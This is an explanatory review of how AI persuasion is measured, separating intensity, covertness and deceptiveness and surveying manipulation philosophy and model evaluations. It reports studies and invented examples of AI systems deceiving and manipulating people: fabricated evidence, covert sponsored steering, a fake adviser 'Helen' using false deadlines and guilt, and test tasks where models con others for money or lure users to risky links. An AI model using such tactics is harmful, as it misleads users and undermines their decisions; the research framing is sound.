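# Measuring AI persuasion: intensity, covertness and deceptiveness as separate properties

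## What a persuasion score leaves out

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. Most research on it concerns large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write and converse. People usually have a typed conversation with the model about a policy, a candidate, a charity or a product. The UK government's AI Security Institute has taken part in some of the largest experiments, and companies also run their own. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests behind the manipulation results that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 3 Pro model. Such tests usually report how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed after contact with the model, compared with people who had no contact with it.

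Two models get the same persuasion score if each moves opinion by ten points on a hundred-point scale. One might announce that it wants to change the person's mind and give a few accurate reasons, while the other poses as a neutral helper and half of what it tells people is false. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found a mild version of this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They told one model to argue with facts and evidence, and in a separate arm told the same model to use fabricated information. With the second instruction, the share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 percentage points higher, and persuasion was 0.7 points lower, a difference too small to tell from chance. The rise in inaccurate claims was too slight to test the effect of wholesale lying, but anyone reading only the persuasion scores would have missed it.

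### The standard experiment

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that is now typical. Each participant rated a British policy stance on three 0-to-100 items, which the researchers averaged. Software then randomly assigned the participant to talk with an AI model instructed to argue for the stance, a human persuader, or a chatbot that discussed a neutral, non-political subject. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of six turns (a turn is one message and its reply) and 14 minutes. Afterwards, the participant rated the same stance again.

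The people who had the neutral chat are the control group, and the calculation depends on them. Answers drift between two ratings for reasons that have nothing to do with argument. People read the question more carefully the second time, or guess what the researchers hope to see. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before they start talking, so this drift should be about the same in each, and subtraction removes it:

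effect = mean rating after persuasion − mean rating after the neutral chat

Analysts usually also adjust for each person's starting score, which makes the estimate more precise. For example, if the control group ended at 52 and the persuaded group at 62, the effect would be ten points. In the first two studies by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), the AI models had an effect of about 13.9 points.

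Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, compares a shift of about ten points to someone walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talking to the barman, and leaving lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine. Papers often call these units "percentage points", but they are points on the rating scale, so a ten-point shift does not mean that a tenth of the audience changed sides. Everyone may have moved ten points, or one person in five may have moved fifty while the rest did not move. The share of people who changed sides has to be calculated separately. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that, among people who began opposed to the stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

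Where studies use different scales, researchers often divide the shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around their mean. The result is called Cohen's d:

d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / standard deviation

A ten-point shift gives d = 0.4 when the standard deviation is 25 points, but 0.3 when it is 33. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports its results this way. Texts from a model with extra training on persuasive arguments moved readers 0.30 standard deviations further than texts from the same model before that training. GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones (d = −0.01). The 0.30 compares two models, while the −0.01 compares a model with a control, so a reader has to check which groups are behind each figure.

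For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a person signs a petition, researchers may report an odds ratio, which is the odds of the outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other. A standard formula converts this to Cohen's d: d = ln(odds ratio) × √3/π. Comparing studies still requires this kind of calculation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) calculated standardized effects from means, sample sizes and test statistics because none of the experiments it included had reported them.

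The score also depends on what the researchers measure and when. The experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) recorded political behaviour as well as attitudes. In a fundraising study by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), one point meant that participants gave, on average, one more penny of a £1 bonus to charity. When the same team went back to people from its attitude studies after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

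### What a model can do and what it tends to do

All of these figures measure efficacy, which is the change in beliefs or behaviour that an attempt causes, compared with a control group. Persuasion is the broader activity of trying to shape someone's beliefs or actions in a way they could in principle resist. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in this wide sense, covering both honest argument and manipulation. Simon uses it only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. The wide sense is more useful here because a persuasion score counts every change of mind, whatever produced it.

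Manipulation is influence that bypasses or degrades a person's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics such as charm, exaggeration and guilt trips. Writers disagree on whether manipulation must be hidden. Deception aims to create a false belief, and El-Sayed and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation. Manipulation doesn't always involve deception, since a person who gives in to a guilt trip may believe nothing false. Deception is also broader than lying because a well-chosen omission can mislead. An omission is not a lie, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, because a lie requires a statement.

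Most efficacy tests instruct the model to persuade. One basic instruction in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) was to be as persuasive as possible. The results are evidence of a capability, and they depend on how hard the testers try to elicit it. In those experiments, the average condition moved opinion by 9.4 points, while the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt moved it by 15.9. How the model behaves when nobody has asked it to persuade is a matter of propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) explains that skill alone predicts behaviour poorly, using the example of a system that may communicate very well but have little tendency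 to manipulate.

For persuasion, propensity is how often a model uses a given kind of influence under stated conditions, whether or not it works. It depends heavily on those conditions. Akbulut and colleagues gave a model the covert goal of winning people over to one side and checked its replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false promises. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of replies contained at least one cue when the prompt asked for such tactics, compared with 8.8% when the prompt gave only the goal and told the model not to deceive. Both versions changed more minds than a set of printed arguments did. Propensity was more than three times as high in the first version, but the researchers found no significant difference in efficacy between the two on the policy questions.

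### Intensity, covertness and deceptiveness

Three properties describe the attempt itself. They are working definitions, and other writers draw the lines elsewhere.

**Intensity** is how forceful a message or conversation is. It includes the strength of the wording, the pressure on the listener, and the number of claims, turns and repetitions.

**Covertness** is how little the listener knows about who or what is trying to persuade them, toward what goal, and with which technique.

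**Deceptiveness** is how far a speaker's statements, implications and selective omissions are designed to produce false beliefs. The design may come from a model's training or an operator's instructions, so the term can apply whether or not a machine has intentions. An honest mistake can make a claim inaccurate, but not deceptive.

Intensity is easy to confuse with efficacy because people call an argument "powerful" when it works. If researchers defined intensity that way, intense messages would persuade better by definition, and no experiment could test the claim. When the two are measured separately, they sometimes rise together and sometimes do not. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) limited an AI to the message length and typing speed of human debaters, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. But in the study by Akbulut and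 colleagues, people whom the model pressured with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move its way. This result is a correlation, and the model may have pressed harder on people who were already resisting.

Scoring covertness and deceptiveness separately requires a rule to distinguish them. Covertness concerns what the listener does not know about the attempt, while deceptiveness concerns what the speaker's words and omissions are designed to make the listener falsely believe, about the attempt or anything else. A chatbot that stays silent about its aim therefore scores primarily on covertness. If it calls its suggestion "our impartial pick", it also scores on deceptiveness, because it is trying to make the listener believe something false. An invented identity scores on both, because the listener does not know who is speaking and believes something false about the speaker.

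Not all philosophers would accept this division. One disputed question in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) survey of definitions is whether deception must create a false belief or can also consist in keeping someone from having a true one. The rule doesn't settle what "deception" means, but it stops testers from recording every undisclosed aim as a lie. A liar always hides the lie, so on a strict reading every deceptive attempt would also be covert. The rule counts that concealment only once, under deceptiveness. A speaker who is open about identity, purpose and general approach can still be deceptive about the facts.

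### One savings fund, eight ways to sell it

In this fictional example, a budgeting app's chatbot recommends the Harbour Fund to a user who has £5,000 to put away. The fund's manager pays the app a commission for each customer. The fund charges 0.9% a year and lost money in two of the last ten years. "High" and "low" mark the ends of sliding scales.

| Intensity | Covertness | Deceptiveness | What the chatbot writes or does |
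|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | "I'm an AI, this app earns a commission on the Harbour Fund, and I'd like you to pick it. It charges 0.9% a year and lost money in two of the last ten years." |
| High | Low | Low | It makes the same disclosure, then thirty accurate points over ten messages, losses included. After each refusal: "I still want to sell you this fund. Let's go through the returns again." |
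| Low | High | Low | It answers one question about saving: "One option is the Harbour Fund. It charges 0.9% a year and lost money in two of the last ten." It never mentions the commission. |
| High | High | Low | It works the fund into every budgeting tip for a month, with fees and losses correct and no word of the commission: "You spent less on food, so that's £40 more for the Harbour Fund." |
| Low | Low | High | "I'm an AI, and this app earns a commission if you pick the Harbour Fund, which I'd like you to do. It has never had a losing year." |
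| High | Low | High | It admits the commission and the aim, then writes again and again: "It has never lost money and the offer closes tonight. Why are you still waiting?" There is no deadline. |
| Low | High | High | "I'm Helen, an independent adviser. You might have a look at the Harbour Fund." There is no Helen. |
| High | High | High | "Helen" writes twenty times in an evening: "It has never lost money, it closes tonight, and your children will pay for it if you dither." |

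Suppose several of these chatbots each raise the share of savings that users put into the fund by ten percentage points, compared with users who read a plain fact sheet. The chatbot that is open and accurate but relentless needs a limit on its messages, or a rule that it drops the subject after a refusal. A commission notice would add nothing, because the user has already read one. The chatbot that mentions the fund once and hides the commission does need a notice, and fact-checking wouldn't help because every sentence it wrote is accurate. The one that discloses the commission but invents a perfect record needs its claims corrected. The high-intensity version of "Helen" needs all of these fixes, because an "AI" label wouldn't correct the false record or the false deadline. The chatbot in the first row may need no fix, even though it raises the share by the same amount.

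Disclosing sponsorship can make a chatbot's persuasion much less covert but only slightly less effective, so a persuasion score alone cannot settle whether disclosure works. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment with real books in which chatbots steered people towards sponsored titles. When the sponsorship was undisclosed, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored title. When people were warned beforehand and each promoted book was labelled, 55.5% did, a difference that was not statistically significant.

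Akbulut and colleagues' finance task is the closest published match to the Harbour Fund. Participants divided a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky one, talked to a model that favoured one of the funds, and then divided the money again. The model's goal was covert in both AI conditions. The prompt for manipulative tactics strengthened existing preferences more than the milder prompt did, but was no better at reversing them. It included instructions to use both emotional pressure and false promises, so the extra effect could have come from greater intensity, greater deceptiveness or both.

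## How communication research and philosophy classify influence

Psychologists and communication researchers separated pressure, deceit and plain argument decades before anyone tested a chatbot. They began by listing techniques. Marwell and Schmitt (1967) named 16 techniques of "compliance-gaining", or getting someone to do what you ask. Their list built on French and Raven's (1959) theory, which traced social power to sources such as the ability to reward or punish, a recognised right to ask, expertise, and being liked. Such lists are deductive, meaning that a theory supplies the categories and researchers look for behaviour that fits them. Other researchers collected examples of behaviour first, then used statistics to identify which differences between tactics people notice.

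### Maps of how people get their way

In *A Multidimensional Scaling of Power Strategies* (1977), Toni Falbo sorted people's written accounts of how they get their way into 16 strategies, and judges rated how similar the strategies were to one another. Multidimensional scaling turns such ratings into a map that places similar strategies close together. The method doesn't label the map's axes, so the researcher has to interpret each one by comparing the strategies at its two ends.

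Falbo classified influence strategies along two axes, direct–indirect and rational–nonrational. Threats are direct and hints are indirect, while reasoning and compromise are rational and threats and evasion are nonrational. A threat can therefore be as direct as a reasoned request, so how openly someone tries to influence another person does not show whether they are offering reasons.

In *Power Strategies in Intimate Relationships* (1980), Falbo and Peplau asked people how they get their way with an intimate partner and identified 13 strategies. Directness was still one axis, with hints, withdrawal and displays of good or bad mood near the indirect end. The other axis now ran from bilateral strategies such as bargaining, which need the partner to take part, to unilateral ones such as simply going ahead. The axes depend on the relationship and the tactics analyzed, so they are not fixed dimensions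 of influence.

Directness is also only a rough guide to covertness. "It's cold in here" is an indirect way to ask someone to shut the window, but everyone in the room understands the request. A seller who tells a client directly to "buy this fund" may be hiding a commission.

Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin (1981), in *A Multidimensional Scaling Validation of an Inductively-Derived Set of Compliance-Gaining Strategies*, argued that a taxonomy is more valid and reliable when its categories come from messages that people construct themselves, and they used scaling to check their own. Their list has separate entries for hinting and deceit, alongside threats, guilt and direct requests, which is an early version of the distinction between leaving an aim unstated and misrepresenting something. One weakness of this approach is that people can only report tactics that they know they use and are willing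 to admit to, and deceit is less likely to meet either condition.

### Explicitness, dominance and argument

James Dillard and several co-authors scored messages on three features instead of sorting tactics into categories. Explicitness is how plainly the message reveals what the speaker wants. Dominance is how much power over the listener the speaker expresses. Argument is how far the speaker gives reasons. Any message has some amount of each, so a researcher can compare two messages in the same category on Falbo's list.

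Researchers can also vary these features. *Exploring the affective impact of interpersonal influence messages* used eight short requests that differed in explicitness and dominance, set in a story in which one person wants to borrow another's class notes. In *Politeness Judgments in Personal Relationships*, Dillard, Wilson and colleagues (1997) showed people video clips of one college student trying to influence another. Separate groups rated politeness (100 people), explicitness and overall dominance (435), dominance in the wording alone (80) and argument (60). Using separate groups was sensible, because a judge who has just called a message rude may then call it domineering too.

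The more dominant a message was, the less polite it seemed, and this relationship was strong. Explicit messages and messages with reasons seemed slightly more polite. Observers therefore don't see asking openly as simply pushing harder. *Relational Judgments in an Influence Context* (1995) also separated explicitness from dominance. How much the speaker seemed to like the listener depended on both, while how involved the speaker seemed depended on liking and dominance.

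Dominance covers much of intensity, but not the number of claims or turns. It is also broader than the strength of wording that language-intensity research studies. Explicitness covers only the part of covertness that concerns the speaker's aim, so an explicit speaker may still use a false name or a technique that the listener doesn't recognise. Argument is part of neither intensity nor covertness, though a speaker who gives thirty good reasons in a row scores high on both argument and intensity.

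### White, grey and black propaganda

Dillard's work has no separate scale for deception about the facts. The usual classification of propaganda, which Jowett and O'Donnell set out in their textbook *Propaganda and Persuasion*, does include it. White propaganda comes from a correctly identified source and tends to be accurate. Black propaganda comes from a hidden or falsely named source and spreads lies. Grey propaganda covers everything between, where the source may or may not be the stated one and the accuracy is uncertain.

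This division came from practice, not from scaling studies or surveys. In the Second World War, the US Office of War Information broadcast openly in America's name, while a branch of the Office of Strategic Services produced leaflets, rumours and radio programmes that seemed to come from inside Germany.

A single scale from white to black works only if openness and accuracy rise and fall together, and often they do not. Soldatensender Calais, a British radio station that began posing as a German army broadcaster in 1943, filled much of its airtime with music and accurate news so that German soldiers would believe the false reports mixed in. Its source was black, but most of its content was white. A government that lies under its own name has a white source and black content, so it has no clear place on the scale. Some writers avoid this problem by classifying on the source alone. The colours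 then measure only covertness, and accuracy needs a separate score. That score would still miss misleading omissions, one of the tactics that information manipulation theory describes.

### What people expect to notice

In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025) sought the views of people on the receiving end of influence, who have had little say in the schemes above. The team, from Bath Spa University and the University of Bath, first screened 2,129 publications and took techniques from 34 of them, drawing on both theories and studies of real conversations. They kept techniques that appeared in several settings, such as families, negotiations and online grooming. They grouped the resulting 42 techniques into seven strategies: rapport and liking, negotiating, appeals to emotion, appeals to logic, appeals to authority, social proof (pointing to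 what other people do or think), and pressure.

A sample of 164 British adults rated 40 of the 42 techniques. The other two were left out because they had confused people in a pilot. Participants imagined a persuader who wanted them to do something they might be reluctant to do, such as hand over money, work for free or steal from their employer. They rated each technique from 1 to 7 on five scales. One ran from persuasion (1) through manipulation (4) to coercion (7). The others measured how harmful the technique itself was, how well it would work on them, how little choice it would leave them, and how hidden the persuader's intentions would be.

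| Technique | Persuasion (1) to coercion (7) | Harm | Covertness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present logical reasons | 1.92 | 2.27 | 3.54 |
| Use humour | 2.81 | 2.22 | 4.75 |
| Be friendly and helpful | 2.96 | 2.11 | 5.06 |
| Persistence | 4.17 | 4.02 | 2.34 |
| Elicit feelings of guilt | 4.49 | 4.56 | 3.13 |
| Threats | 6.60 | 6.17 | 1.71 |

Of the 40 techniques Muir and colleagues studied, friendliness, humour and personal disclosure got the highest covertness scores, and threats got the lowest. This was nearly the reverse of their prediction that manipulative and coercive techniques would be the most covert. The result isn't so strange, because a threat works only if the target understands what the speaker wants, whereas a friendly person may want something or may just be friendly.

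The team then ran a cluster analysis, which groups ratings that resemble one another. Two clusters fitted best. The one they named "persuasion" averaged 2.22 for harm and 4.12 for covertness, while the one they named "manipulative-coercion" averaged 4.89 for harm and 2.53 for covertness. There was no separate cluster for manipulation. Eighteen techniques belonged mainly to the persuasion cluster and twelve to the other. Ten belonged clearly to neither, including emotional pleas, promises of reward and simple requests. The team dropped effectiveness and choice from the analysis because they did little to separate the groups.

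These covertness scores are participants' predictions of how easily they would notice each technique, made after the instructions had told them that someone was trying to get something out of them. People in real conversations get no such warning, and may be much worse at spotting friendliness with a purpose or the use of guilt than these averages imply. The scores also depend on who is rating. The 21 participants who most disliked being influenced rated the techniques as more covert, more harmful and more effective than the 16 who minded least. People also learn to recognise tactics from experience, which is the starting point of the persuasion knowledge model.

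The study is much less useful on deceptiveness. Its description of pressure mentions deceptive behaviour, but none of the 40 techniques is a plain lie. The closest is probably minimising the seriousness of a request.

### Must manipulation be hidden?

Muir and colleagues expected manipulation to be covert because many philosophers define it that way. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum gave the best-known version in *Online Manipulation* (2019). They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weak point in how that person decides. They treat covertness as essential because it separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Someone who hears an argument can weigh it, and someone facing a robber knows why handing over the wallet is sensible, but a manipulated person doesn't know what is influencing the decision and so can't allow for it.

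Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022) that manipulation does not have to be hidden, but is always careless. By careless, he means that manipulators choose a method because it works and do not care whether it shows the other person a good reason to go along. A con artist who rehearses for weeks can still be careless in this sense.

Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, judges influence by the state of mind the influencer tries to produce. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with a correct setting. Beliefs should fit the evidence, for instance, and fear should fit the danger. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from its correct setting. The standard is the influencer's own view of what is correct for the other person, so someone who passes on a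 falsehood they sincerely believe is not being manipulative. Noggle's later work treats manipulation as either trickery or pressure that falls short of coercion.

Two invented cases show the differences. In the first, an open guilt trip, a charity's chatbot writes: "I'm an AI raising money for this charity, and I'm going to try to make you feel guilty. You told me you spent £60 on takeaways this month. That would feed a child here for a month." The facts are right. The user sees what the chatbot is doing, feels awful and donates.

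The other is a hidden but honest nudge, meaning a change in how options appear that leaves every option available. A donations page lists five charities with accurate descriptions. The designers put the most cost-effective one at the top because people tend to pick the first item. Visitors do not notice that the order affects them.

In the guilt-trip case, the chatbot announces both its aim and its method, so it is not manipulating anyone if manipulation must be hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could answer that the user sees the attempt but not how guilt distorts the decision, so part of the influence stays hidden. But people can rarely observe how their emotions affect a choice, so on this reading a sad but fair appeal would also be hidden influence.

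For Klenk, the message is manipulative if the charity chose guilt because guilty people give more, whether or not they have anything to feel guilty about. If the user had promised to donate and forgotten, guilt might point to a real reason to give. For Noggle, the message is manipulative if the charity's staff see nothing wrong with takeaways, because they are then trying to produce guilt that they themselves consider unwarranted. If they sincerely think the spending is shameful, the message is moralising, which may be annoying but isn't manipulative.

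The ratings in Muir and colleagues' study are some evidence against the hidden view. Participants rated eliciting guilt 4.49 on a scale where 4 meant manipulation, although they expected to see through it more often than not. Of 160 ratings of guilt, 130 fell into the manipulative-coercion cluster. Participants also placed friendliness, the most covert technique, on the persuasion side. Covertness thus seems neither necessary nor sufficient for what ordinary people call manipulation. This is evidence about how people use the word, and a philosopher may reply that they use it loosely. Participants also rated whether the speaker's intentions would be hidden, which is a narrower question than whether the way the influence works would be hidden.

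**The nudge.** On the hidden view, the donations page is manipulative however good the top charity is, because the designers exploit a habit that visitors aren't aware of. A line at the top explaining the order and its effect would make the page much less manipulative. Klenk's answer again depends on the designers. They were careless if they would have put any charity at the top for a fee, but not if they chose the order to direct attention to the best reason for giving.

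Noggle's account can classify the order as manipulative or not. A visitor who gives weight to position alone is making a mistake, and the designers are counting on it. But if visitors would otherwise have picked the charity with the cutest photograph, the order corrects a mistake by drawing attention to an option that deserves it. Noggle defends nudges of this sort in *Manipulation, Salience, and Nudges* (2018), where the test for manipulation is whether something gets more attention than it merits.

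El-Sayed and colleagues adopt a distinction by the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby that helps explain why the two cases are hard to fit under a single definition. Some influence bypasses reason by working outside a person's awareness, as the order of the charities does. Other influence, such as a guilt trip, counters reason by stirring up a feeling that the person is fully aware of, against their better judgement. Hiddenness therefore seems essential only if the definition is built around bypassing and leaves out countering.

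This dispute is a good reason for people who test AI models to avoid a yes-or-no label for manipulation. Whether the guilt trip and the list of charities count as manipulative depends on which philosophical account the tester accepts, but each case gets the same ratings for intensity, covertness and deceptiveness under every account. The guilt trip is intense, open and accurate, while the list of charities is gentle, accurate and covert about its technique.

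Klenk's and Noggle's accounts are also hard to apply to a language model, because they depend on what the influencer cares about or believes, and it is unclear whether a model cares about or believes anything in the relevant sense. Looking at the company that deployed the model may not help either, because the company may not have planned, or even know about, a tactic the model picked up in training. Muir and colleagues conclude that a speaker's intentions cannot determine what kind of influence a chatbot is using, and suggest studying how the receiver perceives that influence.

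### Schemes written for AI

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) review earlier definitions of manipulation and find that these differ on four points: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They try to keep intent as part of the concept without requiring that an AI system have a mind.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would improve its score on its training objective. For example, a video recommender trained to maximise viewing time would score better if its users came to prefer whatever most easily keeps them watching, so the incentive exists even if the recommender never acts on it. A system has intent if it behaves as if it were pursuing that change. A rough check is to remove the reward for changing people and see whether the behaviour stops. Covertness is how unaware people are of the ways the system is trying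 to change them. Harm is the damage to the person or to others.

Carroll and colleagues call a system manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. This definition requires neither harm nor falsehood, so a system could manipulate people for their own good, or through a hidden campaign of accurate messages. It does require covertness, so the charity chatbot's guilt trip would again not count as manipulation.

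El-Sayed and colleagues instead sort AI influence by mechanism, the psychological process through which it works. They compiled their list from a literature review and from workshops with philosophers, linguists, neuroscientists and economists, and kept only mechanisms that existing research clearly links to persuasion. They ranked the six mechanisms by their risk of "process harm", which is damage to a person's ability to decide well, whatever the person decides. Deception and lack of transparency rank highest, together with manipulative strategies such as fearmongering and threats. Anthropomorphism (human-like features), trust and rapport, and altering the choice environment are in the middle. Personalisation ranks lowest, because fitting an argument to someone's interests need not impair their reasoning. The team offer the ranking as a guide to which safeguards to develop first and say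 that it is not an exact science.

Under their definition, manipulative output is likely to shape, reinforce or change a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in a way likely to damage the person's decision-making. The definition does not require covertness. It also does not require intent, which makes it easier to apply to a model than Klenk's or Noggle's accounts.

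Mechanisms help a developer see what to fix, but they are less useful for separating intensity, covertness and deceptiveness, because one mechanism can mix them. "Deception and lack of transparency" covers both a chatbot with invented expertise and realistic synthetic content that is only unlabelled. "Manipulative strategies" includes threats, which apply pressure, and unsubstantiated guarantees, which may be false. Cherry-picking facts comes under the choice environment, although it misleads by omission. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that features overlap, and note that a promise of reward is deceptive only if nobody keeps it.

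### What the three properties cover

Harm, intent and rationality recur in these schemes, but intensity, covertness and deceptiveness do not measure them. An open and accurate argument can cause harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded to serve a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing about the child's allergy. Intent is also separate, except that deceptiveness requires a design to mislead. Rationality, which appears in Falbo's work as an axis and in Dillard's as argument, concerns whether the speaker offers reasons, whether gently or relentlessly.

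Choice is the hardest to match to intensity, covertness or deceptiveness. Muir and colleagues' participants felt they would have the least choice when the persuader stated contractual terms (4.64 out of 7, where higher scores mean less choice), slightly less than under threats (4.31). A contract can bind someone without forceful wording, concealment or falsehood, because the constraint comes from the consequences of refusing. A test that allowed a model to impose penalties would need to record them separately.

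The table matches each scheme to the nearest property, though few matches are exact. A dash means the scheme has no category or scale for that property.

| Scheme | Intensity | Covertness | Deceptiveness | Fits none of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falbo | Threats, as one strategy | Direct–indirect, in part | Deceit, as one strategy | Rational–nonrational |
| Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin | Threats | Hinting, in part | Deceit | Promises |
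| Dillard and colleagues | Dominance | Explicitness, reversed | – | Argument |
| White, grey and black propaganda | – | Whether the source is open | Accuracy, in part | – |
| Muir and colleagues | Pressure techniques | Covertness rating | – | Harm, choice, expected effectiveness |
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | – | Required for manipulation | – | Intent, exploited weaknesses |
| Klenk | – | Possible, not required | – | Carelessness about reasons |
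| Noggle | Pressure | Possible, not required | Trickery that causes false beliefs | Other faulty states, such as unwarranted guilt |
| Carroll and colleagues | – | Required for manipulation | – | Incentives, intent, harm |
| El-Sayed and colleagues | Threats, pressure to conform | Lack of transparency | Deception, empty guarantees, cherry-picking | Rapport, personalisation, harm |

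## What current AI persuasion tests vary, hold fixed and score

Most tests of AI persuasion mix pressure, concealment and deceit. A reader can see how a particular test mixes them by checking what the testers tell the model to do, whether they allow it to lie, what participants know about who is talking to them and why, what the testers vary between groups, and what they score.

The fourth question matters most for interpreting a result. If the model hides its aim in every group, comparing the groups cannot show what effect hiding it had. If one group hears both more claims and more false claims than another, comparing them cannot show which difference changed people's minds.

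### Company tests from 2024 and early 2025

In 2024 the AI company Anthropic compared arguments written by three generations of its Claude models with arguments written by people. According to Axios' *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024), the researchers chose 28 topics, with claims for and against each, and recruited 3,832 participants. Participants rated their support for a claim, read an argument of about 250 words, and rated their support again.

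Anthropic used four prompts to produce the arguments. In one, it asked the model for a compelling case, in another for the rhetoric of an expert persuasive writer, and in a third for logical reasoning. In the last, it let the model make up facts, statistics and "credible" sources. Anthropic then averaged the results of all four into one persuasiveness score per model.

The deceptive prompt was the most persuasive of the four, but averaging the scores obscures this. In an invented example, one model moves readers by 0.4 points under each honest prompt and by 0.8 when it may lie, while another moves them by 0.5 under every prompt. Both average 0.5, though only the first is more persuasive when allowed to lie. Permission to lie is also a poor measure of deceptiveness, because a model allowed to invent evidence may not do so, and finding out whether it did requires checking its arguments.

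OpenAI's system cards for o1 and GPT-4.5 (reports on a model's abilities and risks, published at release) include a test called ChangeMyView, named after a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Models replied to posts from the forum, and human raters scored these replies and real human ones for persuasiveness from 1 to 5. A model's result was the chance that a randomly chosen reply from it would score higher than a randomly chosen human reply. GPT-4o and o1 scored between 80% and 90%. The raters were judging arguments written for somebody else, and nobody measured whether the raters changed their own minds, so the test measures how persuasive an argument looks rather than its efficacy.

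The other two OpenAI tests had no human participants. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another model, which has been told it has $100. In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get another to say a secret codeword without arousing suspicion. MakeMeSay's rules require concealment, and lying is an obvious tactic in MakeMePay, so the tests can't show how well a model would do without concealment in the first case or lying in the second.

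The ranking of models in MakeMePay also depends on whether they are scored by success rate or by money taken. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of conversations, more often than OpenAI's other models, partly because it asked for only two or three dollars. As a result, it tended to collect less per payment than they did.

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to separating the properties in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They gave Gemini 1.0 models several tasks with human participants:

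- In Charm Offensive, the model tried to build rapport, and participants rated how much they liked and trusted it.
- In Hidden Agenda, it posed as a helpful assistant while trying to get the participant to do something risky, such as clicking a suspicious link or running code.
- In Money Talks, it tried to persuade the participant to give money to charity.
- In Web of Lies, it argued for an answer to a factual question, sometimes the right answer and sometimes a wrong one.

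Web of Lies is the most useful of these for measuring deceptiveness, because its true and false answers share a task and a scale. Comparisons between tasks are much harder. Charm ratings and click rates on a bad link have no common unit, and the tasks also differ in length, aim, stakes and what the model hides.

The results of all these tests are now mainly of historical interest, but the designs still matter because later tests reused parts of them. Anthropic's tests covered Claude 1 to Claude 3. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it formally tracks. Google DeepMind's more recent manipulation results come from the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

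### The largest experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* is the most detailed test so far of what makes a chatbot persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political stances, on subjects from rail investment to police use of facial recognition. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, among the most capable in May 2025. Persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about subjects such as cats, dogs or working from home.

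The team randomly assigned the model, the prompt, any extra training for persuasion, and whether the model received information about the participant. Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points with a single message and by 2.9 points more in a conversation.

Size and personalisation mattered less than many people had feared. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with 1.6 more points of persuasion. Giving the model personal information, such as the participant's age, party and reasons for their view, added 0.4 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, which the team attribute to OpenAI's further training of the later one.

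Of the eight prompting strategies, arguing with facts and evidence worked best. This "information prompt" produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Telling personal stories and citing what other people think were less effective than information. Moral reframing (fitting the argument to the listener's values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views before arguing) were less effective than the basic prompt.

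To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. They call the number per conversation "information density". Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The correlation across prompts was 0.77, but its uncertainty interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the strength of the relationship is very uncertain. Across all the randomised conditions, information density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion, and for 75% among models that companies had already trained for general use.

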